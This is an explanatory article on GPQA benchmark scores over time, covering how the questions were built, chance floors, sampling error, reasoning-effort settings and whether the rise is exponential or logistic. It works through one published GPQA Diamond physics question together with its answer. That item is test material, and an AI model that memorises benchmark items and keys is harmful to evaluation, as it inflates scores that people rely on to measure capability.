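# Benchmark Scores over Release Dates: Do GPQA Results Follow an Exponential Curve?

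## What GPQA tests and how scores have risen

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. David Rein and seven colleagues released it in November 2023 as a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to compare AI models. A program checks each model's answers against a key, and the share that are correct is the model's accuracy, or score. Scores have risen from 39% for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 to about 96% for the best models of autumn 2026. Plotted against release date, they form a steep curve, and commentators have called the rise exponential.

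### Writing and checking the questions

"Google-proof" means that the questions are hard to answer even with a search engine. Vals AI, a company that tests models, says on its results page *GPQA Diamond* (2026) that the questions require deep understanding and reasoning, not just recalling or looking up facts. Rein's team checked this on people, and Rein later described the procedure in a post on a New York University (NYU) website.

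An expert spent roughly half an hour writing each question. Another expert in the same field tried to answer it, the team allowed one revision, and then a third expert tried it. Three skilled people from outside the field also attempted every question, with large bonuses for correct answers. Rein had planned on roughly 20 minutes a question for them, but they spent more than 35 on average. The experts earned almost $100 an hour, and the whole set cost about $120,000, not counting Rein's salary.

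The experts' attempts also test the answer key. If a specialist independently reaches the writer's answer, the question probably has a single correct answer. Across all the questions the team collected, expert validators agreed with the writer 65% of the time. In a quarter of the disagreements, the validator's written comments described making a mistake, and counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%. The remaining disagreements come from some mixture of faulty questions and mistakes the experts didn't notice.

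Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a stricter selection of 198 questions. A question qualified if both expert validators answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. In addition, according to Vals AI, no more than one of three non-experts could have answered it correctly. Some answer keys are probably still wrong, because a validator can agree with the question's writer for a bad reason. Rein estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are sound, and guesses that the error rate is small.

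Vals AI and Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for a free program that runs the test, both include the same sample physics question. Two quantum states have lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the test-taker must choose an energy difference large enough to tell them apart clearly. The options are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts, a unit of energy on the scale of atoms.

The energy of a short-lived state spreads over a width of roughly ħ/τ, where τ is the state's lifetime and ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ eV-seconds. This width is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ eV for the shorter-lived state and about a tenth of that for the other. The answer is 10⁻⁴ eV because it is the only option larger than these widths. The calculation takes one line, but the question is difficult because solving it requires knowing which relation to use, and that relation is hard to search for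 without already knowing what it is about.

The model receives the question and the options as plain text. In its version, Vals AI prompts the model to reason step by step and end with a sentence that names a letter. A program extracts the letter and compares it with the answer key; the reasoning is not graded. The set has 198 questions, so each is worth about half a percentage point.

### The chance floor and the human scores

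Each question has four options, so a model that picks letters at random will score 25% on average (the chance floor). On the Diamond set, that is 49 or 50 correct answers, give or take about six, so a score of 28% is no real evidence that a model knows any science.

The floor also means that a score overstates the share of answers a model knows. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly at the others, its expected score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75. By this formula, a model that scores 50% knows only a third of the answers. GPT-4's score of 39% corresponds to knowing about 19%, and a score of 92% to knowing about 89%. The formula is only a rough guide, because real models can often rule out an option or two before guessing.

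A model can score below the 25% expected from random guessing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat and 13% for open-mistral-7b. Poor formatting caused both low scores. The scoring program gives no credit for an answer that isn't in the required form, even if it is correct.

Skilled non-experts score only a little better than chance. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, another independent results page, puts them at 34%, even with web access. The score for experts in the relevant field is usually given as about 70%, which OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) uses as its baseline.

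The expert accuracy figure is less certain than a horizontal line on a chart suggests. Artificial Analysis gives 65% for the 198 Diamond questions, but Rein's NYU post gives that number as the validators' accuracy on the whole collection. Inspect Evals lists both 65% and 69.7%, and credits the second to the original GPQA paper. R&D World, a trade publication, gives 81.2%, which it took from Stanford University's annual AI Index and describes as the accuracy of expert validators.

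Selection probably accounts for part of the spread. A question entered the Diamond set only if at least one of its two expert validators had answered it correctly, which inflates the validators' scores on that set. Experts who haven't seen the questions before are a fairer comparison. OpenAI recruited some with PhDs in 2024, as its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes, and the 70% may well come from their answers. Selection lowers the non-experts' scores, because a question qualified only if at most one in three of them had answered it correctly. Their average on Diamond therefore can't exceed 33.3%, so the 34% must describe a larger set of questions, and they must have done worse on Diamond itself. The 25%, 34% and 70% markers are still accurate enough for reading a chart, but not for establishing the exact month in which a model passed the experts.

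### From 39% to 96%

When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39%, according to OpenAI, far below the expert baseline. Two years later, in December 2025, OpenAI reported a score of 92% for GPT-5.2.

Much of the rise between those scores came with reasoning models, which are trained to work through a long chain of steps before answering. OpenAI introduced its first, o1, in September 2024. It scored 77.3% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 50.6% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model, and was the first model to beat the experts OpenAI had recruited. OpenAI said this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve.

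The gain varied widely by subject, though each point on a GPQA chart averages over these differences. The score rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics and from 40.2% to 64.7% in chemistry, but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology.

By autumn 2026 the best scores were close to 100%. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 96.0% for that model (190 of the 198 questions) and 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Artificial Analysis independently measured 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Testers' results do not always agree this closely, though Epoch AI found that developers' GPQA scores mostly match its independent runs. Vals AI, whose highest score was 95.45%, had by then stopped running the benchmark on new models.

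OpenAI's reported GPQA scores rose by 53 points in the 25 months to December 2025, or about two points a month. The next four points took roughly nine months. Whether progress slowed in 2026 depends on the measure. The monthly gain in points fell sharply, but the share of wrong answers halved over the same nine months, from 8% to 4%.

### Why the horizontal axis is a date

Plotting benchmark scores against release dates shows how fast the best score is rising, which a ranking at a single moment can't show, and gives forecasters a trend to extend. Epoch AI (2024) launched its public collection of benchmark results with two tests, one of which was GPQA Diamond, and said it aimed to help people understand what AI systems can do and where they are headed. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has a similar purpose. It presents the institute's measurements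 as trends for policymakers, industry and the public, and finds that performance in some areas is doubling every eight months.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) charts the best model's result each year as a percentage of the human baseline rather than showing the raw score, so a value above 100% means the model beat that baseline. With a GPQA baseline of 81.2%, a score of 93% appears as about 115%.

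A chart could also plot scores against training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, which is closer to the causes of improvement. But developers often keep this figure secret, and Stanford HAI notes that the most capable models are now among the least transparent. Release dates are public for every model that customers can use. They are also useful to governments and companies planning ahead, which want to know when something will happen.

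Release dates are convenient for plotting scores, but they combine the effects of larger training runs, better methods, longer reasoning when answering, and companies' decisions about when to ship. The chart also omits models that developers keep for internal use. The slope of the line measures how fast scores have risen, but the chart alone is not enough to determine why they rose at that pace or whether the pace will last.

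### The claim that the rise is exponential

Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania who writes about AI, argued in an early 2026 essay that most graphs of AI ability follow an exponential curve. As examples, he plotted scores on GPQA and three other tests over time. All four showed rapid gains with few signs of slowing, he wrote, at least until models reached the top possible score.

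In mathematics, a quantity grows exponentially if it increases by a constant percentage per unit of time, which gives it a fixed doubling time. In everyday speech, "exponential" often just means "very fast". A quantity that doubles every eight months grows eightfold in two years, and each year's gain is larger than the last, so anyone who expects last year's gain to repeat will underestimate the growth. The doubling time alone would be enough for a forecast as long as the pattern held.

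Mollick expects new uses of AI to appear suddenly as its abilities cross thresholds, and people's views of it to change almost overnight. He urges organisations to experiment now. He thinks the curves would become even steeper if AI systems began to speed up the building of their successors. He accepts that improvement might stall, but would not bet on it.

A percentage score cannot grow exponentially for long. GPQA scores rose from 39% to 92% in two years, and one more doubling would require 184%. Someone who cites GPQA as evidence of exponential progress must therefore mean either that early scores rose exponentially or that some underlying ability keeps growing exponentially after the score nears 100%. Dated GPQA results are enough to examine the first claim, but the second needs a measure with no upper limit.

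## What goes into one point on the chart

A point on a GPQA chart pairs a model's score with its release date. Both depend on choices that the chart rarely shows. In October 2024, Anthropic reported 65% for its new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran that version 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points, while Vals AI lists 59%. The best scores rose by about two points a month between 2023 and 2025, so the ten-point gap between Anthropic's and Epoch AI's results equals about five months of progress.

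### Prompt, format and reasoning effort

Epoch AI believes that different test settings caused the disagreement over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It could not trace the exact cause, because testers often don't publish their prompt or temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* compares four common programs for running GPQA. Two tell the model to think step by step and two don't, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1.

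These differences matter less than they once did. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and got average scores between 74% and 80%. Repeated runs with identical settings varied by about as much. *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) describes a similar result for GPT-4o. Switching between polite and commanding prompts changed how often the model got particular GPQA questions right, but the differences averaged out over all questions.

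Answer format can matter much more. Yi-34B-Chat scored 15%, ten points below random guessing, and that is an average over 16 runs, so bad luck can't explain it. Random guessing would score 15% if the scoring program could read only three in five answers. If Yi-34B-Chat did better than chance on the answers the program could read, then the program failed to read more than two in five.

Faults in the connection to a model also lower scores. Testers usually reach open models through hosting companies, and Epoch AI found that some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers. One host never received the instruction that set how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. Such faults were more common with newly released models than with established ones, which makes the latest points on a chart the least reliable.

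That instruction, the reasoning effort, strongly affects the score. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (*What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, 2026) ran eight models on GPQA Diamond at every effort setting they could afford, with four attempts at each question. The table shows five of the models, and a dash marks a setting without a result.

| Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
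| GPT-5.6-luna | 64.0% | 81.8% | 84.8% | 88.9% | 90.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 82.4% | 91.0% | 90.7% | 92.3% | 93.1% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.8% | 78.8% | 84.6% | 88.8% | 90.0% | – |
| Inkling | 67.4% | 65.3% | 81.2% | 84.3% | – | 87.9% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 84.2% | – | 91.5% | – | 94.3% |

GPT-5.6-luna gains 26 points between its lowest and highest effort settings, about half the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. More effort doesn't always help. Claude Sonnet 5 and Inkling both score slightly lower at "low" than with no reasoning, though chance could account for drops of two or three points. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) already showed the effect of effort, listing 67.1%, 73.1% and 80.1% for gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high. Tools added no more than a point.

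A chart that shows each model at its best setting compares older models, which had no such setting, with newer ones that generate thousands of words on a question. The chart fairly shows what customers could get at each date, but part of its slope comes from the extra computation newer models use when answering.

### Sampling error

Even with identical settings, a score from 198 questions is only an estimate. Suppose that a model would answer a share *p* of all questions of this kind correctly, and treat the Diamond questions as a random draw from that larger population. Each question then adds 1 to the total with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and a quantity like that has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The average of 198 independent results has a variance 198 times smaller. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and *p*:

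SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/198)

This gives a standard error of 3.6 points at a score of 50%, 2.1 points at 90% and 1.4 points at 96%. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so for a measured score of 50% it runs from 43% to 57%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error next to every score.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that error bars calculated with this formula are usually too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. For scores close to 100%, they are also centred too high, because the true accuracy can be further below the score than above it. For 190 correct answers out of 198, the formula gives an interval from 93.2% to 98.7%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that accounts for the 100% limit, runs from 92.2% to 97.9%.

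Running the test many times removes only part of the error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of noise. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently on different tries. Data noise arises because another set of 198 equally good questions would have been slightly easier or harder for that model. Their variances add up to the total variance. Averaging over *K* runs divides the prediction variance by *K* but does not change the data variance, since every run uses the same questions.

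Miller considers a case where a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Prediction noise then makes up two-thirds of the variance. On 198 questions, 16 runs would reduce the standard error from 3.6 points to 2.2, and infinitely many runs would reduce it only to 2.1. The reduction was smaller for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the 3.5 points the formula gives for a single run at 55% to the roughly 3 points Epoch AI reports after 16 runs.

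Prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question, can still be large. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, GPT-4o answered each question 100 times. Requiring all 100 answers to a question to be right, rather than just a majority, lowered its score by about 18 points.

Data noise matters less in a comparison of two models, because both answer the same 198 questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. An unusually difficult set lowers both scores, and much of that effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In Miller's notation, the variance of the difference is Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*), so a positive covariance reduces it. If the errors were independent and each model had a standard error of 2.1 points, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times as large, or 3.0 points, and the gap would have to reach about 6 points to be significant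 at the usual 5% level. With positive covariance, a smaller gap is enough.

Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, the smallest gap an ordinary comparison can detect between typical models scoring near 50% is 11 points. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. This method needs each model's result on every question, but a chart shows only totals. Some gaps are too small for any method to detect. For example, Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on its second-highest effort setting and 96.1% on its highest, a difference of less than half a question.

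### Developers' scores and independent scores

Developers choose their own test settings and have a reason to prefer ones that raise their scores. Epoch AI checked for this by comparing published scores with its own results for eight models released between 2023 and 2025. It used the best model from each developer among those it had tested, and checked whether the two scores differed by more than sampling error would explain.

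The GPQA scores that developers reported exceeded Epoch AI's own measurements by at most 2.8 points, the gap for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. xAI reported 87.5% for Grok 4, and Epoch AI measured 87%. Epoch AI also found no sign that developers had inflated their results by letting a model answer many times and counting the most common answer.

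The comparison is good evidence against large exaggerations, but it could easily miss small ones. Epoch AI's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so a model's gap had to be roughly 4 to 6 points to count as significant. Mistral AI had published no score for its model, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company endorsed. Six of the other seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch AI measured, and across all seven the reported scores averaged 1.1 points higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not in the sample because Claude Opus 4.1 represented Anthropic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ten-point gap is more than three standard errors, so it would have counted as significant.

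Mixing the two kinds of score can distort a trend more than using either kind alone. For GPT-4, the usual starting point, OpenAI reports 39%, while Epoch AI's list of dated results gives 31%. A chart that starts with the lower figure and ends with a developer's own score shows eight points more progress than one that uses developers' scores throughout.

### What the release date stands for

The release date, which sets a point's horizontal position, can also be ambiguous. One Epoch AI dataset gives 15 February 2024 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and another gives 24 May. If scores rise two points a month, that difference corresponds to about six points of score. Models are also released some time after training ends, and the delay differs between companies and models.

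Scores improve with release date for several reasons. Epoch AI examined one of them, training compute, separately, using early models whose compute was known or estimated. Most models trained with less than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations scored no better than chance. Above that level, accuracy rose by around 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute.

Better methods also raised scores. DBRX, released in March 2024, used about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations and scored 30%. DeepSeek-V2 came out less than two months later and scored 42% with well under half the compute. Epoch AI's figures show a similar pattern at a larger scale. GPT-4 scored 33% in 2023 and Llama 3.1-405B scored 51% a year later, while estimated compute less than doubled, from 2.1 to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, the extra compute accounts for about 3 of those 18 points, or 8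 if GPT-4's true compute is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

The 12-point result does not apply to later models. It excludes OpenAI's o1 and many other top performers because Epoch AI could not estimate their training compute. If it held throughout, the rise from 39% to 92% would have required about 26,000 times as much training compute. Much of the gain came from longer reasoning instead. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet three times on the same date, at 66%, 77% and 80%. Reasoning seems to explain the difference, since in Vals AI's tests the model scored 67% without extended thinking and 75% with it.

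### Which models to plot

The slope also depends on which points go on the chart. Epoch AI's list contains 122 GPQA Diamond scores for models released from June 2023 to September 2025, and some models have several scores from different settings. The table gives the slope of the least-squares line for each selection of points. A straight line is only a rough summary of such data, but it makes the selections easy to compare.

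| Scores on the chart | Number of scores | Points per month |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 122 | 2.3 |
| Google | 15 | 3.1 |
| OpenAI | 29 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 21 | 2.0 |
| Mistral AI | 15 | 1.5 |
| Running record | 12 | 2.4 |

Google's line is twice as steep as Mistral AI's, partly because Google's first model in the list dates from February 2024. Its line therefore excludes the earlier months, when scores rose more slowly.

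The running record includes only models that beat every earlier score. Its slope is almost the same as the slope for all models, partly because of which models Epoch AI happened to test. The early part of the list includes many small models that score close to chance, while no model from 2025 scores below 45%. Because weak models become rarer over time, the average rises faster than it would if the mix of large and small models stayed the same.

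The two lines differ much more in height, with the record line about 15 points above the line for all models. The record line crosses the experts' 70% in November 2024, and the line for all models crosses it in June 2025. The record is the natural choice for showing what the best available model can do. The choice of points also affects which type of curve appears to fit.

A running record is biased upward. A score that is too high, whether through luck or leaked questions, enters the record and stays there until a later model beats it, while a score that is too low has no effect. For example, Epoch AI's scores for three successive versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 are 84%, 67% and 85%. The 67% is more likely to reflect a faulty run or a different setting than a real collapse and recovery within about ten weeks. It pulls down the line for all models but doesn't change the record.

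Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose five models each have a true accuracy of 90%, and their scores each have a standard error of 2.1 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the five scores will be about 92.5% on average. The real excess is smaller because the models answer the same questions, so their errors are partly correlated. The excess grows with the number of close competitors.

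Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much luck inflates the top score on 14 benchmarks, though not on GPQA. They repeatedly drew random samples of each benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again on every sample, and measured how far the top model's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. After rescaling for the smaller samples, they found inflation of between 0.09 and 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, it was 0.9 points. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

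GPQA Diamond has fewer questions than SWE-bench Verified, so its sampling errors are 1.6 times as large at the same accuracy. In Epoch AI's list the record rose 11 times, and 3 of those rises were two points or less. The large rises, such as the 15 points between o1-mini and o1 in late 2024, are far too big to be explained by sampling error. The small rises in mid-2025, from 84% to 85% and then 87%, are within the range of sampling error.

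## Linear, exponential and logistic growth in a capped score

Drawing a trend through GPQA scores requires choosing a set of points and a type of curve, and four types matter here. In the formulas below, *s* is the score as a fraction (0.39 for 39%), *s*₀ is the score at time zero, *t* is time in years and *e* is about 2.718. The other letters are constants that set each curve's steepness and position.

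| Curve | Formula | What happens near 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | *s* = *s*₀ + *bt* | Passes 100% without slowing |
| Exponential | *s* = *s*₀e^(*rt*) | Passes 100% while still getting steeper |
| Logistic | *s* = *c*/(1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))) | Levels off at the ceiling *c* |
| Exponential decay of errors | 1 − *s* = (1 − *s*₀)e^(−*qt*) | Closes the same share of the remaining gap every year |

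A linear score gains the same number of points every year, while an exponential score grows by the same percentage. An exponential score with growth rate *r* doubles about every 0.69/*r* years, and errors that decay at rate *q* halve about every 0.69/*q* years. A logistic score reaches half its ceiling at time *t*₀. The ceiling can be below 100%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits a logistic with a 92% ceiling to the GPQA record, but later models have scored above 92%.

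The next table shows the four curves when they all pass through 40% in year 0 and 60% in year 1, with a logistic ceiling of 100%.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Logistic | Error decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0% | 18% | 12% | −35% |
| −1 | 20% | 27% | 23% | 10% |
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 80% | 90% | 77% | 73% |
| 3 | 100% | 135% | 88% | 82% |
| 4 | 120% | 203% | 94% | 88% |

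Only the logistic curve stays between 0% and 100% both forward and backward in time. The exponential passes 100% about three months after year 2, and the error-decay curve gives a negative score in year −2.

Published charts also include exponential curves that run into the 100% cap. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a reply to Mollick's essay, examines the exponential he drew through scores on GDPval, a test in which experts compare AI work with that of experienced professionals. The curve doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March 2026, so it would have passed 100% around 21 April. Mollick's GPQA curve reached 100% at the end of 2025, and he drew it flat after that.

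### Relative growth rate

The clearest way to tell an exponential from a logistic is the relative growth rate, which is the slope of the curve divided by its current height. For an exponential it is always *r*. Differentiating the logistic formula gives

d*s*/d*t* = *ks*(1 − *s*/*c*),

and dividing by *s* leaves a relative growth rate of *k*(1 − *s*/*c*). This is close to *k* while the score is a small part of the ceiling, and falls to zero as the score approaches it.

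In *The Logistic Equation*, a section of a calculus textbook, Strang and Herman apply the formula to deer in Kentucky. With plenty of food and no hunting, a deer population doubles every three years. They assume the state has 900,000 deer and room for about 1,073,000, so the population is at 84% of its ceiling. The logistic equation predicts about 979,000 deer three years later, a gain of 9% instead of 100%.

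Another textbook section, *Population growth and the logistic equation*, plots the relative growth rate against population size. Exponential growth gives a horizontal line, and logistic growth gives a line that falls to zero at the ceiling. World population figures from 1998 to 2010 lie close to a downward line that reaches zero at 12.5 billion people.

At 35% of the ceiling, a logistic's relative growth rate is 0.65*k*, about a third below its initial value. With a 100% ceiling, a logistic that takes one year to double from 1% to 2% needs about two years and one month to double from 35% to 70%. GPQA scores never pass through the lowest part of such a curve, because random guessing earns 25%, where the relative growth rate is already a quarter below its initial value.

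A logistic curve rises fastest at half its ceiling. Between 30% and 70% of the ceiling, its slope stays within 16% of the maximum, so that stretch looks much like a straight line. Near the top, the remaining gap shrinks by an almost constant factor each year, as it does when errors decay exponentially. Part of a logistic curve can therefore resemble any of the other three curves, depending on which scores the record covers.

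### Odds and log-odds

For a score *s*, the odds of a correct answer are *s*/(1 − *s*), the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. A score of 50% gives odds of 1, 90% gives 9, and 98% gives 49. Unlike the score, the odds have no upper limit.

For a logistic with a 100% ceiling, the formula rearranges to

*s*/(1 − *s*) = e^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀)).

The odds therefore grow exponentially at the constant rate *k*, even while the score levels off. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) = *k*(*t* − *t*₀), so the log-odds follow a straight line in time. Strang and Herman derive the same result for any ceiling *c*, with *c* − *s* in place of 1 − *s*.

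Log-odds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 correspond to scores of 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. A rise from 50% to 73% is therefore as large in log-odds as a rise from 95% to 98%. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses this scale to predict the scores that models of a given size can reach at a given release date. Its predictions always stay between 0% and 100%, because any log-odds value converts to a percentage in that range.

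The scale also magnifies small differences near the top. On GPQA Diamond, going from 99 to 100 correct answers raises the log-odds by 0.02, while going from 194 to 195 raises them by 0.29. One lucky answer can therefore move a strong model's log-odds about 14 times as far as a mid-scoring model's. A perfect score has infinite log-odds and can't appear on the chart.

### Correcting for guesses

Log-odds assume a minimum score of 0%, but random guessing on GPQA gives 25% on average. The formula (*s* − 0.25)/0.75 estimates the share of questions a model answers without guessing, where *s* is its score. It converts 25% to zero and leaves 100% unchanged.

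Examiners use the same correction for people. Frary's *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* describes it as subtracting a proportion of the wrong answers from the right ones. With four options the proportion is one third, so a score *s* becomes *s* − (1 − *s*)/3, which equals (*s* − 0.25)/0.75. According to *Scores Normalization*, Hugging Face applies the correction to GPQA results on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of AI models. A chart that mixes those results with uncorrected scores would show false changes in performance.

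The correction for guessing matters most for low scores. A score of 36%, which is within the range of published GPT-4 results (31% to 39%), becomes about 15%. On a logistic curve with a 100% ceiling, relative growth has slowed by 36% from its initial rate at a score of 36%, but by only 15% at a score of 15%. Whether GPQA's first scores fall early on the curve or well into it therefore depends on the chosen floor.

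The correction also changes the number of doublings. A rise from 36% to 96% is 1.4 doublings of the raw score but 2.7 of the corrected score. But the time the error rate takes to halve stays the same, because the correction multiplies every error rate by 4/3.

The 25% floor is an assumption. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called it "usually totally implausible" that test-takers either know an answer or guess at random. If a model can rule out two of the four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, it guesses correctly half the time, and its real floor is 50%. A score of 60% would then mean that it knew 20% of the answers, while the standard correction gives 47%.

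An analyst can also keep the raw scores and build the floor into the curve:

*s* = 0.25 + (*c* − 0.25)/(1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))).

With a 100% ceiling, this curve is steepest at 62.5%, halfway between the floor and the ceiling, while a logistic that starts from zero is steepest at 50%.

### Four claims that "exponential" can make

Mollick uses "exponential" for both test scores and AI-generated video, but he gives no measurements of video quality, so for video the word can only mean that progress is fast. For test scores, it can also mean that over each fixed period the score doubles, the error rate halves, or the odds of a correct answer double.

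The table shows whether each claim holds for a hypothetical model series whose score rises from 50% to 90% in one year and to 98% in the next.

| Claim | First year | Second year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score doubles on a schedule | × 1.8 | × 1.09 | False |
| The error rate halves on a schedule | ÷ 5 | ÷ 5 | True; it halves about every 5.2 months |
| The odds double on a schedule | × 9 | × 5.4 | False; the doubling time grows from 3.8 to 4.9 months |
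| Progress is fast | + 40 points | + 8 points | No fixed test |

If the score had kept growing at its first-year rate, it would have reached 162%. With steady growth in the odds, it would have reached 98.8%, less than a point above the actual 98%. On GPQA Diamond that difference is about one and a half questions, far too small to show which of the two claims is right.

The growth pattern depends on the timing as much as on the scores. If the first step had taken 13 months and the second 10, the odds would have doubled about every 4.1 months in both periods, while the error rate would have halved faster in the second period than in the first. With a correction for guessing, the odds would grow 13-fold and then 5.6-fold over the original two years.

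If the error rate halves steadily or the odds double steadily, the curve on an ordinary chart of scores eventually flattens. This explains part of the disagreement over Mollick's essay. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* reports that he wrote in a post on X that "technically" he meant logistic improvement. It objects that this is not a minor concession, because a logistic score slows down while an exponential one keeps speeding up. That is right about the score, but when a score follows a logistic curve with a 100% ceiling, its odds do grow exponentially, so the claim needs to name the quantity that is growing.

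### Why a flattening score need not mean slowing ability

According to the same reply, the GPQA chart, taken at face value, is evidence that improvement in AI itself is slowing. The reply also says the ceiling might be misleading and cites three other tests, but their scores can't exceed 100% either.

Test scores can follow an S-shaped curve even when ability rises at a constant pace. Suppose a test has 100 questions at seven levels of difficulty, with 5, 10, 20, 30, 20, 10 and 5 questions at the successive levels. Each model correctly answers every question up to its own level and none above it. If ability rises by one level a year, the yearly scores are 5%, 15%, 35%, 65%, 85%, 95% and 100%.

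Now suppose that ability rises faster each year, by one level in the first year, two in the second, three in the third and four in the fourth. The scores are 5%, 35%, 95% and 100%. The last year adds only five points, although ability rose more than in any other year, because the test has no questions hard enough to measure the full gain.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that on real benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, the bend in a score curve may reflect the choice of questions. If a designer chose many questions of similar difficulty, a ten-point gain early on can represent a different amount of progress from the same gain later.

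Methods that estimate ability from many tests are meant to get around the cap on any one test's score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats each score as an S-shaped function of the gap between a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty, and its estimates of ability rise over time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. Scores on a single test can therefore level off while broader measures of ability rise at an increasing rate.

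The odds might serve as the missing measure of ability. In the discussion of *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Toby Ord compares a contest to a draw from a hat, in which each side's strength is the number of tickets it puts in. The odds of winning are the ratio of the two numbers. If each question is a contest between model and test, a model that scores 90% has nine tickets for every one of the test's. Steady progress in log-odds would then mean exponential growth in the model's tickets.

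But this strength describes success on a particular set of questions. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* gives the example of two people who score 6 and 4 out of 10 on their maths homework. Their odds are 3:2 and 2:3, a ratio of 2.25, but that doesn't make the first person 2.25 times as good at maths. According to the essay, the logistic link between score and ability is a convention, and other S-shaped links can fit benchmark data just as well. Each link spaces the same models differently on the ability scale.

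A logistic GPQA curve is therefore compatible with ability that is rising steadily, speeding up or slowing down. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that the evidence for exponential growth in AI abilities is weak. They note that METR, a research group that tests AI models, thought accuracy could not show whether growth is exponential because accuracy has an upper limit. METR instead measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes successfully half the time.

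## Which curve fits the GPQA record

GPQA scores now cover more than three years, long enough to test the curve types against one another. Epoch AI's list ends in September 2025, and its highest score is 87%, for xAI's Grok 4. Vals AI's results continue the series to 1 September 2026. The table shows each model that scored higher than every earlier one, with its odds of answering a question correctly. The last two models' scores come from Vals AI, and their release dates come from a separate Epoch AI dataset.

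| Release date | Model | Score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2023 | GPT-4 | 31% | 0.45 |
| 11 July 2023 | Claude 2 | 35% | 0.54 |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 42% | 0.72 |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 0.89 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 49% | 0.96 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54% | 1.17 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 62% | 1.63 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 77% | 3.35 |
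| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 4.00 |
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 5.25 |
| 5 June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (new version) | 85% | 5.67 |
| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 | 87% | 6.69 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7% | 11.0 |
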